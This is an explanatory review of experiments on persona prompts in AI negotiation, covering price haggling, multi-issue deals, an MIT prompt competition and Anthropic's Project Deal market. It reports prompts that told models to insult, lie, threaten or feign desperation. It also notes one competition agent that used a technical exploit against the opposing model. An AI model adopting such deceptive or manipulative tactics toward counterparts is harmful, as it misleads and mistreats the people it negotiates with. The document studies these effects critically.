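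The hostile buyer held firmer but reached no agreements, while the kind buyer reached agreement in 20% of disputes. All the reported rates are multiples of 10%, which suggests about ten conversations per prompt, so the difference may be only two deals. Han and colleagues also didn't test a buyer without a personality prompt, so the kind prompt alone may explain the difference in firmness.

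## Hard bargainers in single-price haggling

Hard-bargaining personas have done much better when haggling over a single price than in Han and colleagues' refund dispute, at least when some price was acceptable to both sides. These negotiations are the best evidence that a ruthless persona can make money.

### Insults and begging from GPT-4

*How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024) introduced NegotiationArena, a platform on which two models bargain in a fixed message format. One of its games is the haggle that Jeon and colleagues later used, in which the seller's cost is 40 ZUP and the buyer's limit is 60. To test personas, Bianchi and colleagues had the November 2023 version of GPT-4 play both sides. The first player never had a persona, while the second had a "cunning" persona, a "desperate" persona or none. Each pairing played each game 80 times.

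The cunning buyer's prompt began "You are cunning and sly in your plan to spend less ZUP" and then told it to humiliate and insult the opponent. The desperate buyer had to fake desperation and beg. Researchers still use such characters. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), for example, uses sellers who beg or insult to test how robust trained negotiators are.

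The cunning persona's risks were clearest in a longer version of the ultimatum game, in which two players bargain over how to split $100 and get nothing if they fail to agree. Without a persona, the second player never got more than half. The cunning player won 82% of the games that had a winner, but its average payoff was about $49, nearly the same as without the persona, because some of its games ended with no deal. In one exchange, it turned down $50, demanded $70 and got $65. If every deal had paid it $65, an average of $49 would mean that about a quarter of its games ended with no deal.

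Begging worked better. Bianchi and colleagues report that pretending to be desperate could raise a player's payoff by 20% against the standard GPT-4.

Both personas raised the buyer's payoff in single-price haggling, but GPT-4 without a persona already paid only about 41 ZUP on average across four seller models, which gave it about 19 of the 20 ZUP of surplus. A persona could add more than about 1 ZUP to that only if the seller sold at a loss.

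The same experiments suggest why a hard opening might pay. GPT-4 tended to propose a price halfway between the last two offers, and the final price followed the seller's opening price closely, with a correlation of 0.72. Suppose both players always split the difference in this way. If the seller opens at $p_1$ and the buyer at $p_2$, their offers converge on

$$\frac{p_1 + 2p_2}{3}.$$

A seller who opens at 80 and a buyer who opens at 40 would end up near 53.3. If the buyer opened at 30 instead, the price would end up near 46.7. The buyer would save almost 7 ZUP just by opening lower, as long as the seller keeps splitting the difference.

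Naming a character trait in the prompt had less effect. Bianchi and colleagues also tested a buyer whose limit was about ten times the seller's cost. This buyer made the mistake of answering the seller's opening price with a higher offer in 41% of trials, compared with 11% for the ordinary buyer. Telling the buyer to be "self-interested" made no significant difference.

### Seven characters in 1,737 games

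In *Mimicking Human Emotions*, Jeon and Suh (2024) gave four GPT models seven personas, including a control with no particular personality, in the NegotiationArena haggling game. Aggressive and self-centered personas did better than altruistic and cooperative ones. The larger study by Jeon and colleagues used the same personas with six models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-Chat. It used three prompts for each persona, so the results depend less on a single wording.

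Six models with seven personas make 42 players. If each had sold once to all 42, including itself, there would have been 1,764 games. The study has 1,737, and the totals for each model and persona fit this design with a few games missing. Each persona was therefore played by about the same mix of models, against about the same mix of opponents, so the competitive persona didn't do well just because better models played it.

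| Persona | Average price as seller | Draws as seller | Average price as buyer | Draws as buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 55.96 | 3.6% | 46.38 | 3.6% |
| Cunning | 55.08 | 4.9% | 47.04 | 2.4% |
| Selfish | 51.57 | 4.9% | 49.04 | 3.6% |
| Control | 47.54 | 8.8% | 50.99 | 7.7% |
| Desperate | 47.50 | 5.3% | 46.74 | 3.2% |
| Cooperative | 43.88 | 3.2% | 52.39 | 9.2% |
| Altruistic | 43.63 | 8.0% | 52.33 | 8.9% |

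Competitive sellers got 8.42 ZUP more than control sellers, and competitive buyers paid 4.61 ZUP less than control buyers. Jeon and colleagues give no margins of error, but each persona played about 250 games in each role. Even if individual prices had a standard deviation of 15 ZUP, the margin of error on a difference between two personas would be about 2.6 ZUP. Both competitive gains are well above that, but the selfish buyer's gain of 1.95 ZUP is below it.

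Jeon and colleagues define a draw in one place as a game without an agreement and in another as a sale at exactly 50. Their averages count every draw as a price of 50, which credits each side with a gain of 10 even if no sale took place. The competitive players' lower draw rate might therefore mean that they lost fewer deals, or only that they split the surplus evenly less often.

Draws are rare enough that the competitive persona earns more than the control however they are counted. If every draw was a failed deal, competitive sellers earned 15.6 on average and control sellers 6.7, while competitive buyers earned 13.3 and control buyers 8.2. These gaps are slightly larger than the published prices suggest. In the worst case for the competitive persona, where all its own draws were failed deals and all the control's were sales at 50, it would still be ahead by 8.1 as a seller and 4.2 as a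 buyer.

This is effective maximization, at least on average against this mix of opponents.

### How much of the gain comes from ruthlessness?

Desperate buyers, who pleaded poverty, paid 46.74, only 0.36 more than competitive buyers. That difference is far too small to show that either approach worked better, so pleading poverty served buyers about as well as aggression. Desperate sellers got almost exactly the same price as the control, possibly because their instructions were worded in a way that suited a buyer.

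The selfish persona gained a little less than half as much as the competitive one in both roles. Jeon and colleagues describe the selfish character as systematic, driven by logic and reluctant to concede without a clear reason. Their competitive character also puts pressure on the counterpart and may open with an extreme price. The difference in gains suggests that the tactics mattered, since the two should have done about equally well if caring about one's own gain were enough.

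The goal may have mattered too, since the cutthroat persona included an order to spend as little as possible. The separate goal line contained only instructions to buy with ZUP and pay at most 60, so a control buyer with that line and no persona would have had no order to get a good price. No group in the experiment combined such an order with a neutral character.

*How Personality Traits Influence Negotiation Outcomes?* (Huang and Hadfi, 2024) comes closer to isolating the effect of character, because its prompt contained no bargaining tactics. In 1,499 negotiations, copies of GPT-4 haggled over goods from Craigslist listings. Every seller was told to get a higher price and every buyer to get a lower one. Each player also received fifteen adjectives, three for each of five personality traits, and was told to reflect that personality in the negotiation. A player low in agreeableness might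 be "distrustful", "immoral" and "stingy".

The more agreeable the seller, the less it gained (a rank correlation of −0.26) and the more it conceded (0.26). So even without tactical orders, a harsh character had some effect on sellers. For buyers, the correlation between agreeableness and gain was only −0.06. Even among sellers, agreeableness accounted for only about 7% of the variation in gain rankings, and conscientious sellers, described with words such as "orderly" and "responsible", also gained more (0.13). There was no comparison group without a personality, so agreeable sellers may have done worse than they would have without one, while disagreeable sellers did no better.

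Huang and Hadfi also had GPT-4 label the strategy behind each message. Disagreeable players used assertive strategies more often, and those strategies were associated with higher gains for sellers, while empathy and concessions were associated with lower gains. The adjectives may have changed the players' tactics, which then changed the price. But the experiment didn't assign the strategies, so other differences between the players could have contributed.

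### Weak players leave room

Some models in Jeon and colleagues' study were very poor sellers. Gemini 1.5 Flash sold at an average of 40.07 across all its personas, barely above cost. That average includes 16 sales above 50 and 16 draws counted as 50, so its other 262 sales must have averaged less than 39, which is below cost. Any firm instruction might help a model like that, even one as simple as "never sell below 45".

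Some buyers seem to have made the opposite mistake and paid more than their limit of 60. A seller won at any price above 50, yet the average price in the games sellers won was 59.53, so either nearly all the losing buyers paid their full limit or some went over it. The buyer in the sample game had 100 ZUP, which was enough to go over. Part of the competitive sellers' profit may therefore have come from buyers who broke their instructions.

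The choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of persona. Among sellers, average prices differed by up to 12.3 ZUP between personas and 15.0 ZUP between models. Among buyers, they differed by up to 6.0 ZUP between personas and 5.9 ZUP between models. Replacing GPT-4 Turbo with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the seller would have raised the average price by 11.3 ZUP, more than the gain from replacing the control persona with the competitive one.

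The weakest sellers didn't respond most to personas, which suggests that personas don't help mainly by improving weak sellers' results. Jeon and colleagues trained a program to predict the sale price from the two players' models and personas, then calculated how much each persona contributed to the prediction (its SHAP value). On their measure of how far personas moved the price, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best seller, scored 13.0, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 9.3, and GPT-4 Turbo, the second-worst seller, scored 5.1. But the measure covers all seven personas, so Claude may have scored high because it gave so much away when it played an altruist. The published tables don't show how much the competitive persona alone moved the price for each model.

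Later models differ widely in their bargaining even without personas. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer and took only 24.3% of the surplus in the deals it closed. OpenAI's o3 took a high share of the surplus and closed a high proportion of its deals by opening high and then conceding enough to reach agreement. A competitive persona could plausibly help Gemini 2.5 Flash. It has less to add to o3, which already opened high without one, and might make o3 concede too little at the end.

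### The other side's character

The results averaged in the persona table varied widely by opponent. Jeon and colleagues found that competitive and cunning sellers won most often and got high prices against altruistic and cooperative buyers. Aggressive buyers likewise pushed altruistic and cooperative sellers down to low prices. Altruistic and cooperative characters made up two sevenths of the opponents in the study, so someone whose counterparts are less generous should expect a smaller gain. *LLMs with Personalities in Multi-issue Negotiation Games* (2024) similarly reports that less agreeable agents exploited more agreeable ones.

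Jeon and colleagues discuss the pairings mostly in words and don't single out games between two competitive players, but their averages allow a rough estimate. The mean price over all games, counting draws as 50, was 49.3. Prices averaged 6.7 above that with competitive sellers and 2.9 below it with competitive buyers. If the effects of the two personas add up, the prices would be about as follows.

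| | Control buyer | Competitive buyer |
|---|---|---|
| **Control seller** | 49.3 | 44.6 |
| **Competitive seller** | 57.7 | 53.1 |

The SHAP values, +7.33 for a competitive seller and −2.71 for a competitive buyer, give a similar price of 53.9 when both are competitive. These are estimates, not observed results. Each pair of personas played only about 36 games, and the two effects may not be additive.

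On these numbers, each side does better with the competitive persona whatever the other side does. A buyer facing a competitive seller can limit the loss by using the persona, paying 53.1 ZUP instead of 57.7. But when both sides use it, the price is still about 4 ZUP higher than between two control players. The seller gains what the buyer loses, and the pair still has 20 ZUP to share as long as the deal closes.

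Huang and Hadfi report that assertive strategies reduced the players' "joint utility", which sounds like a loss of money for the pair. Their measure is the product of the two sides' gains, scaled by the surplus. In the 40-to-60 haggle it would be

$$\frac{(p-40)(60-p)}{20^2}.$$

The score is 0.25 at a price of 50 and 0.16 at 56, although the two gains add up to 20 in both cases. A lower score therefore means a less even split, and assertive sellers could cause it without reducing the total gain.

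Models may also soften when they face a tough opponent. *Kiss up, Kick down* (2024) used pictures of characters as personas and varied how aggressive they looked. In its haggling game, a higher offer meant harder bargaining. With a very aggressive picture, GPT-4o's offers averaged $68.90 against a mild-looking opponent and $63.77 against an equally aggressive one. With a mild picture, they averaged $57.11 against a mild-looking opponent and $51.77 against an aggressive one. GPT-4o thus offered about $5 less against an aggressive opponent, whichever picture it had, though two aggressive players still bargained harder than two mild ones. Claude 3 Haiku at first seemed to respond only to its own picture.

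This easing off would help two hard bargainers agree on a price, but it doesn't always happen. In *Deal Me Maybe*, half the negotiations were designed to have no price that both sides could accept. Pairs of neutral players reached a deal in 16.4% of their negotiations, and pairs of angry players did so in 0.03%.

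## Lost agreements and deals with several issues

In Jeon and colleagues' haggling game, competitive personas won better prices and lost at most 3.6% of deals. In other negotiations, hard bargaining prevents many more agreements, so a persona that gets better terms can still leave its user with less money. This risk is greater when the two sides have several issues to settle, because both can gain by trading one issue for another, and they lose that gain too if the deal fails.

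### What trading adds

Suppose Ann and Ben have to divide ten apples, ten bananas and ten crepes, and get nothing if they don't agree. Ann values an apple at $1, a banana at $2 and a crepe at $3. Ben values them at $3, $2 and $1. If they split every pile evenly, each gets goods worth $30. If Ann takes all the crepes, Ben takes all the apples and they split the bananas, each gets $40. Negotiation researchers call bargaining integrative when trades can increase the total value, as they do here, and distributive when the total is fixed, as in haggling over a single price.

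Now suppose a ruthless Ann insists on seven of everything. That is worth $42 to her, which is $12 more than an even split of every pile but only $2 more than the trade. A milder Ann who closes 90% of her deals would average $27 with even splits and $36 with trades. The ruthless Ann has to close 64% of her deals to match the first average and 86% to match the second. If she closes 70%, she does better than a milder Ann who splits every pile evenly but worse than one who trades.

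A tough negotiator can still trade. If Ann demanded all the crepes and all the bananas, she would get $50 and leave Ben $30. To do this, she would have to notice that Ben cares most about the apples.

*LLMs with Personalities in Multi-issue Negotiation Games* used this game in 2024 with GPT-4 Turbo. Each player's prompt described it as high or low in one of five personality traits, which made ten characters. These characters played 500 games with the three goods and 1,000 in which they divided $100. Players earned nothing if they had no deal after six rounds. The character closest to a ruthless persona was low in agreeableness, and its description included "aggressive, competitive, feels superior to others". Every player's goal was to maximize its profit.

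When dividing $100, the disagreeable character did very well in the deals it closed. Against the highly agreeable character, it kept an average of $67 when it made the opening offer and $59 when it didn't. But it had one of the highest failure rates, and it reached no agreements with highly conscientious players, players low in openness or other disagreeable players. When failed games were counted as zero, the characters with the lowest failure rates earned the most.

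With three goods to trade, the share of games that ended in agreement rose from 64.3% to 89.0%. The disagreeable character still earned a lot per deal, but the highly agreeable and highly open characters earned nearly as much, because they were better at finding trades that suited both sides. This is consistent with the example of Ann and Ben, in which toughness adds little to the gains from a good trade.

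The game made trading unusually easy because the prompt gave each player the value the other placed on the goods. Real negotiators have to find this out, which may be harder for a hostile one. The study also didn't test GPT-4 Turbo without a personality, so it can't show whether the disagreeable character did worse than the plain model. Hard bargainers weren't the only cause of failure. Of the 130 three-good games that reached the final round, 64 ended with a player refusing the last offer and getting nothing.

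### A round robin of 197 prompts

In February 2025, MIT ran a much larger test, a competition in which people from around the world wrote prompts for AI agents that then negotiated with each other (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025, *Advancing AI Negotiations*). Many entrants assumed that a ruthless agent would do best, according to Walsh in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*.

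Every prompt ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The organizers began each prompt by telling the model to pretend it had "never learned anything about negotiation" and to base its behavior entirely on the entrant's advice. In the final, the agents bargained over the price of a used chair, a distributive case. They also negotiated a rental contract and an employment contract, both integrative cases with several issues that mattered more to one side than to the other. The organizers judged agents on what they earned, the total value they created with the other side, the impression they made and how few messages they needed.

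Each of the 197 agents in the final negotiated every case twice with every other agent, once in each role, which makes 38,612 negotiations per case and about 116,000 in all. The preprint's main text gives 253 entrants and rounds the total to about 120,000 negotiations. The version published in *PNAS* in 2026 covers more than 180,000, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). That figure includes a preliminary round in which 254 agents haggled over a used table.

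Vaccaro and colleagues had GPT-4.5 score each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth and, separately, for dominance. One of the researchers scored a fifth of the prompts by hand and mostly agreed with the model. The table shows their estimates of how much more or less an agent earned when its prompt scored ten points higher on warmth or dominance, first across all negotiations and then only among those that ended in a deal. Bold figures are statistically significant. An agent that reached no deal earned nothing in the table and chair cases and 500 points in the contract cases.

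| Case | Warmth, all | Dominance, all | Warmth, deals only | Dominance, deals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table ($) | **+1.2** | −0.2 | **−1.2** | +0.1 |
| Chair ($) | **+0.6** | **+0.6** | −0.2 | **+0.8** |
| Employment (points) | **+22.3** | +5.2 | **−6.6** | **+5.6** |
| Rental (points) | **+45.2** | −3.3 | **−17.9** | +2.0 |

Warm agents earned more overall in all four cases because they closed more deals, although they tended to earn less in the deals they closed. In the final's three cases, agents that scored ten points higher on warmth had a deal rate about two percentage points higher.

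Two points matter in the rental case because a failed negotiation scored far less than a deal. The average agent closed 63% of its rental negotiations and averaged 1,900 points. Since a failure scored 500, each deal must have brought about 2,720, some 2,220 more. An agent ten points colder would have needed about 124 completed deals to make up that difference through its better terms.

The results for dominance are more encouraging for anyone who wants a tough agent. Dominant agents earned more per deal in the chair and employment cases, and in the chair case they still earned more when failed deals counted as zero. They didn't lose significantly more deals in any of the four cases. The other side can reject an aggressive offer and keep negotiating. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared people, language models and statistical programs in a game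 with several players. The programs made aggressive proposals, which the other players often rejected, and earned the most.

Failed deals also account for most of the differences in joint gains. In the rental case, the average total that an agent and its counterparts earned together ranged from 2,708 to 4,891 points, depending on the agent. Nearly all completed rental deals had a joint value of around 5,470 points, while a failure left the pair with 1,000. On those figures, an agent with the lowest deal rate, 39%, would average about 2,740, and one with the highest, 87%, about 4,890, which covers almost the whole range. Vaccaro and colleagues take the range as a sign of how much integrative skill matters, but tough agents don't seem to have missed many good trades in the deals they closed. A ten-point increase in dominance score lowered the joint value of a completed rental deal by only about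 3 points.

An agent's warmth helped its counterpart even more than it helped the agent. In the rental case, a ten-point increase in warmth was associated with about 45 more points for the agent and 65 more for the other side. The agent's owner is still better off, unless the owner cares only about beating the other party.

The 157 entrants who took part in both rounds wrote colder and more dominant prompts on average after seeing their first results. By the estimates in the table, the extra dominance would have helped with the chair, but the loss of warmth would have hurt everywhere.

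### Warm and dominant at once

Because warmth and dominance are separate scales, a negotiator can become firmer without becoming less friendly. Vaccaro and colleagues tested whether a high score on one scale changed the effect of the other, and found that the two effects on earnings were roughly additive. A ruthless persona is usually high in dominance, which improved the terms of some deals, and low in warmth, which lost deals.

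Three prompts from the competition show the contrast. "The Art of the Deal", modeled on Donald Trump's book, scored 100 for dominance and 0 for warmth. Its instructions were to lie, threaten, attack and never show weakness. "Therapist 2.0" scored 95 for warmth and 85 for dominance. Its instructions were to make the other side feel completely understood, then use whatever the agent learned to get as much value as possible out of the deal. "Mr. Nice Guy" scored 95 for warmth and 20 for dominance, with instructions to thank people sincerely in about every other message.

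The estimates from the competition give the following average earnings for agents with these scores. These figures are predictions for a typical prompt with that style, so these particular agents may have done better or worse.

| Style | Chair ($) | Employment (points) | Rental (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold and dominant (0 and 100) | 25 | 1,495 | 1,619 |
| Warm and dominant (95 and 85) | 30 | 1,699 | 2,054 |
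| Warm, not dominant (95 and 20) | 26 | 1,665 | 2,075 |
| Average of all agents | 28 | 1,634 | 1,900 |

The cold and dominant style falls below the average in every case, by the widest margin in the rental contract. Dominance helps when price is the only issue, but it makes little difference for warm agents in the contracts.

Sample conversations show how the ruthless agent lost money. In the chair case, the seller could always get $40 from a furniture store, and the buyer could get a similar chair there for $120. The Art of the Deal, as the seller, asked for $150. The buyer offered $125, $85 more than the seller's fallback and $5 more than the store charged. The agent called this too low and held out for $140. The buyer dropped to $120, the agent called that laughable, and the buyer left for the store. The agent had acted like a maximizer but was left with its $40 fallback. MIT Sloan reports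 that other agents routinely walked away from The Art of the Deal, and that it struggled to earn much as a result.

Therapist 2.0 opened at the same price, $150, against a different buyer. It asked about the buyer's plans for the chair, lowered its price in small steps and sold the chair for $126 with a small cushion included. Mr. Nice Guy opened at $100 and sold for $80. These are single conversations, but they match the general pattern in one respect, which is that the agent that was both firm and friendly kept its buyer talking until it got a good price.

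The overall winner, NegoMate, relied more on preparation than on character. Its prompt made the model write a private analysis before bargaining, covering its aims in order of importance, the other side's likely priorities, a plan for concessions and a walk-away price. In the two contract cases, it earned the most points of any agent and came third for the total it created with the other side. Its counterparts gave it the second-best ratings. In one negotiation over the chair, it set a minimum of $100 as the seller and sold at that price, which gave it $60 of the $80 surplus.

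One of the agents that claimed the most value used a technical exploit against the opposing model, so its high earnings don't show whether a tough persona works. Counterparts rated it among the worst 12% of agents.

### How far the competition can be trusted

There were an enormous number of negotiations but only 197 prompts in the final, and the people who wrote them chose the style. Someone who wrote a warm prompt may also have written it more carefully in other ways. Vaccaro and colleagues didn't assign warmth at random, so the coefficients show which kinds of prompts did well but can't prove that adding warmth to a given prompt would raise its earnings.

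The scores also measure something slightly different from character. A prompt that never mentions friendliness gets a low warmth score, just as an insulting one does. One entry, "Loser", only told the agent to be the worst negotiator possible, and it scored 0 on both scales. Cold prompts as a group may have done badly partly because a few were careless or deliberately bad. Dominance covered tactics such as setting an ambitious opening price and using one's alternatives, so an agent could score high by haggling competently without being ruthless. These tactics may explain part of the extra money in the chair case.

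Every agent in the competition ran with an entrant's advice, so the results don't show whether the average ruthless agent did better or worse than GPT-4o-mini would have done with only the instructions for each case.

GPT-4o-mini was also a poor negotiator. Two buyers in the sample conversations offered more than the store's price. The buyer who faced Mr. Nice Guy's opening price of $100 mentioned the store's $120 and asked for "a price closer to that". A stronger model might be harder to provoke into leaving, so coldness would lose fewer deals, or better at recognizing a bluff, which would make dominance less useful. Each negotiation was also separate, so no agent had to deal again with someone it had insulted.

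Research on people partly supports the general pattern. *Being Tough or Being Nice?* (Hüffmeier and colleagues, 2014) combined many experiments on distributive bargaining and found that hard bargainers got better economic results, while soft ones left the other side more satisfied. *Personality engineering with AI agents* cites a study by Jeong and colleagues in which communicating warmly in distributive negotiations led to worse economic outcomes, and one by Barry and Friedman in which agreeable people were at a disadvantage when bargaining over a fixed sum but not when there were trades to find. Kopelman and colleagues, however, found that negotiators who deliberately displayed positive emotion closed more deals and won more concessions. The findings on people differ from the competition's mainly on haggling over a price, where warmth seems to cost people money but went with higher average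 earnings for GPT-4o-mini.

### When the seller needs the money

Jared Curhan, one of the competition's organizers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating even if the other treats it badly. The competition didn't vary the agents' alternatives, but *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation* came close to doing so by telling half of its sellers that they needed cash quickly.

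Two copies of Gemini 3.6 Flash haggled over 12 items from Craigslist listings, in English or Korean. The headstrong buyer was told to anchor firmly on its target price and to concede slowly, and only when conceding seemed necessary to save the deal. The cooperative buyer was told to reach a deal quickly and concede readily. The neutral buyer had no such instructions. The headstrong prompt contains no hostility, so it describes more a bargaining tactic than a cutthroat character.

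Cooperative buyers reached agreement 98.6% of the time in both languages, far more often than headstrong buyers (34.0% in English and 59.7% in Korean) or neutral buyers (25.0% and 73.6%). But cooperative buyers also conceded a lot to reach those agreements.

The study expresses each price as a number $z$, where 0 is the buyer's private target and 1 is the seller's. If a buyer gains nothing by paying the seller's full target, its expected payoff, as a share of the distance between the targets, is the deal rate times $1 - z$. The table gives this payoff for each kind of buyer, with the deal rate and the average price in brackets.

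| Language and seller | Cooperative | Neutral | Headstrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, no hurry | 0.06 (100%; 0.94) | 0.08 (11%; 0.27) | 0.04 (14%; 0.71) |
| English, needs cash | 0.24 (97%; 0.75) | 0.35 (39%; 0.09) | 0.37 (54%; 0.32) |
| Korean, no hurry | 0.29 (97%; 0.70) | 0.37 (50%; 0.25) | 0.24 (28%; 0.12) |
| Korean, needs cash | 0.57 (100%; 0.43) | 0.93 (97%; 0.04) | 0.89 (92%; 0.03) |

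In English, when the seller was in no hurry, the cooperative buyer closed every deal but gained almost nothing because it paid close to the seller's target price. The headstrong buyer gained even less. It did better than the cooperative buyer only when the seller needed cash, and it did so in both languages. This fits Curhan's point about poor alternatives.

The neutral buyer, which was given no persona, is the fairer comparison. With Gemini 3.6 Flash, it did better than the headstrong buyer in three of the four conditions. In the fourth, where the negotiation was in English and the seller needed cash, the headstrong buyer was ahead by only 0.37 to 0.35.

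One reason is that the neutral buyer was already very stubborn. With an English-speaking seller in no hurry, it made a deal in only 4 of 36 negotiations. In 28 of the 32 failures the buyer walked away, usually within eight turns, because it treated its target price as an absolute limit. The headstrong instructions allowed a late concession to save the deal, which may be why headstrong buyers closed slightly more deals than neutral ones in English, at higher prices.

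The results also depend on how much the item is worth to the buyer. If it is worth more than the seller's target, by half the distance between the two targets, the buyer loses more from each failed deal and has less reason to hold out for a better price. The cooperative buyer then beats the headstrong one in every condition except Korean with a seller who needs cash.

The difference between the languages is harder to explain. Buyers opened with almost the same offers in English and Korean, but Korean-speaking sellers conceded more as the haggling went on. They also softened their refusals and counteroffers more often, though still only 11.7% of the time, compared with 3.6% in English. Since the researchers translated the persona along with the conversation, the Korean word for a headstrong attitude may be milder or stronger than the English one. In either case, a company that tests a tough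 persona in one language can't assume the persona will earn the same in another.

Each condition had 12 items and three runs, so some of these figures rest on very few deals. The average price for headstrong buyers facing an English-speaking seller in no hurry comes from only five. In a repeat of the experiment with Qwen3.7 Flash, cooperative buyers closed 48.6% of their deals in English, about half the share they closed with Gemini. Headstrong buyers closed 33.3% and neutral ones 22.2%. In Korean, too, Qwen's headstrong buyers closed more deals than its neutral ones (45.8% against 36.1%), whereas Gemini's closed fewer.

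## Project Deal, a market with real goods

In December 2025, Anthropic let Claude buy and sell its employees' belongings. Unlike in the haggling experiments described so far, the goods actually changed hands. Some employees asked for an aggressive negotiator, but Anthropic's *Project Deal* (April 2026) found no statistically significant benefit from such instructions. A stronger model did get better prices and make more deals.

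### How the market worked

Sixty-nine employees at the San Francisco office volunteered. Each had a $100 budget, which Anthropic later paid out as a gift card, plus what the person's agent had earned and minus what it had spent. Before trading began, Claude interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Anthropic used the answers to write a system prompt for each agent.

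The agents then traded on Slack, a workplace chat service. A program called on them in random order, and each could post an item, make an offer or close a deal, all in ordinary language. Their owners couldn't approve a deal or correct a mistake, and one man's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once, with the same people, goods and instructions. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Only one of the four was real, an all-Opus market, and participants didn't learn which until they had filled in a survey about all four. In that market the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and participants brought in the goods and exchanged them.

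The four markets produced 782 deals, with a median price of $12 and a mean of $20.05. Each market had about 575 items for sale, so roughly a third of the items sold.

### What aggressive instructions earned

One participant, Brian, told Claude to "negotiate hard and lowball at first" when buying. Another, Mark, wanted to be "thought of as nice and not a haggler". Anthropic had Claude read all the interviews and judge whether each person had asked for aggressive negotiation, then compared those who had with everyone else.

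Unlike the cutthroat personas in the ZUP game, Brian's instruction describes a tactic rather than a character. The comparison here also lacks the ZUP game's neutral baseline, because "everyone else" includes people like Mark, who asked for a gentle agent.

The table gives Anthropic's estimates. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the instructions had no effect. The last column gives an approximate 95% confidence interval, calculated from each estimate and its p-value.

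| Outcome | Effect of aggressive instructions | p-value | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that an item sells | +5.2 percentage points | 0.43 | −8 to +18 |
| Price as seller, adjusted for asking price | +$0.95 | 0.275 | −$0.8 to +$2.7 |
| Price as buyer | +$0.56 | 0.778 | −$3.3 to +$4.5 |

None of the three estimates is significant, and aggressive buyers paid slightly more rather than less. But the intervals are wide. About a third of items sold, so a change of between −8 and +18 percentage points could mean anything from a quarter fewer sales to 50% more. Aggressive buyers might have saved as much as $3.30 on an average purchase of $20, enough for most people to think it worth saying one sentence in an interview.

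If both seller estimates were exactly right, aggression would have raised the average revenue per listed item by about a fifth. Anthropic writes that aggressive users "didn't have a better chance of selling items", which is too strong, because an estimate of 5.2 points would have needed about six times as many participants, or more than 400, to be statistically significant.

Each person gave a single interview, so an aggressive seller was aggressive in all four markets. The extra markets show what the same 69 people's agents did on other occasions, but they add no new aggressive people, so they provide less evidence here than markets with different people would.

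Anthropic also did not assign the instructions at random, so people who asked for a hard bargainer may have differed from their colleagues in what they owned, what they wanted and how badly they wanted it. For buyers, Anthropic compared purchases from the same seller, which removes only some of these differences. If Brian bought a seller's bicycle and Mark bought the same seller's coffee mug, Brian would have paid more however well his agent haggled.

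### The asking price

Before any adjustment, aggressive sellers' items sold for about $6 more on average. However, these sellers had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews, and once Anthropic adjusted for this, the difference shrank to the $0.95 in the table.

Whether that adjustment is right depends on why the asking prices were higher. Someone selling a $100 snowboard has more reason to ask for tough bargaining than someone selling a bag of ping-pong balls. If that explains the $26, the extra $6 comes from the goods, and Anthropic was right to remove it.

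But an aggressive person may also ask more for the same thing, and final prices followed opening prices in Bianchi and colleagues' experiments. Suppose two people own identical lamps and would each accept $10. The mild seller asks for $20 and gets $15, while the aggressive one asks for $40 and gets $22. Adjusting for the asking price would remove much of the benefit that the study was meant to measure.

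The measure that Anthropic describes could even reverse the result. In a footnote, it explains that it looked at the fraction of the spread between the minimum and the asking price that the agent captured:

$$\frac{\text{sale price} - \text{minimum price}}{\text{asking price} - \text{minimum price}}$$

The mild lamp seller captures $5 of $10, or 50%. The aggressive one captures $12 of $30, or 40%, so it looks like the worse negotiator even though it earns $7 more.

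That footnote also leaves the size of the adjusted effect unclear. A fraction isn't measured in dollars, yet Anthropic reports the result as $0.95. If the figure were a plain fraction, aggressive agents would have captured an additional 95% of the spread, which is far too large to describe as a shrunken effect. If it were in percentage points, the effect would be close to zero. Anthropic may have converted the result into dollars, or the footnote may describe a different regression from the one that produced the number. A change of units alone wouldn't affect the p-value of 0.275, so the lack of significance is more reliable than the "around $1" estimate.

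Both explanations for the higher asking prices are probably partly true. A gap of $26 is large in a market where the average item sold for $20, which suggests that aggressive sellers had more valuable items. But they weren't noticeably less likely to sell them, so there is no sign that their higher prices deterred buyers.

Adjusting for the price an owner named in the interview does make sense if the question is only whether telling an agent to be aggressive improves its haggling from that point on. Owners named their prices before the agents did anything, so a high price was the owner's own choice. Even so, the agents seem to have had some freedom over what to ask. An Opus agent and a Haiku agent offered the same lab-grown ruby in two markets, working from the same interview, and the Opus agent asked for $60 while the Haiku agent asked for $40. An aggressive agent could therefore have listed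 an item above its owner's figure, and the adjustment would not remove that part of its effect.

### The cowboy

Claude may have ignored the instructions, which could explain the weak results. Anthropic doubts this, and its best example is Rowan, who asked his agent to "talk in the style of an exasperated cowboy down on his luck" and, when asked how dramatic to make it, said really dramatic.

The agent kept up its cowboy persona throughout. While selling a toy dog, it described gazing wistfully at the sunset and recalled drought and dust storms. It advertised for a bicycle under the title "This Weary Cowboy's Last Hope" and mentioned that it had up to $100 to spend, which a careful buyer would not have revealed. Another agent offered a ten-year-old folding bike for about $75. The cowboy described wiping away a tear, pointed out the worn tires and a faulty latch, and offered $55. The seller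 suggested splitting the difference, and the cowboy described taking off his hat and agreed to $65.

Rowan's character is closer to the desperate personas of earlier experiments than to the ruthless ones, but it shows how thoroughly Claude would adopt a manner on request. A general failure to follow instructions is therefore unlikely to explain the results on aggression. However, Rowan's cowboy instructions were about speech. An agent's words can differ from its choices, as they did in Sun and Zhang's experiments, so an agent told to negotiate hard might write curt messages and still split the difference. Comparing aggressive agents' opening offers and concessions with those of the other agents would settle whether they bargained harder.

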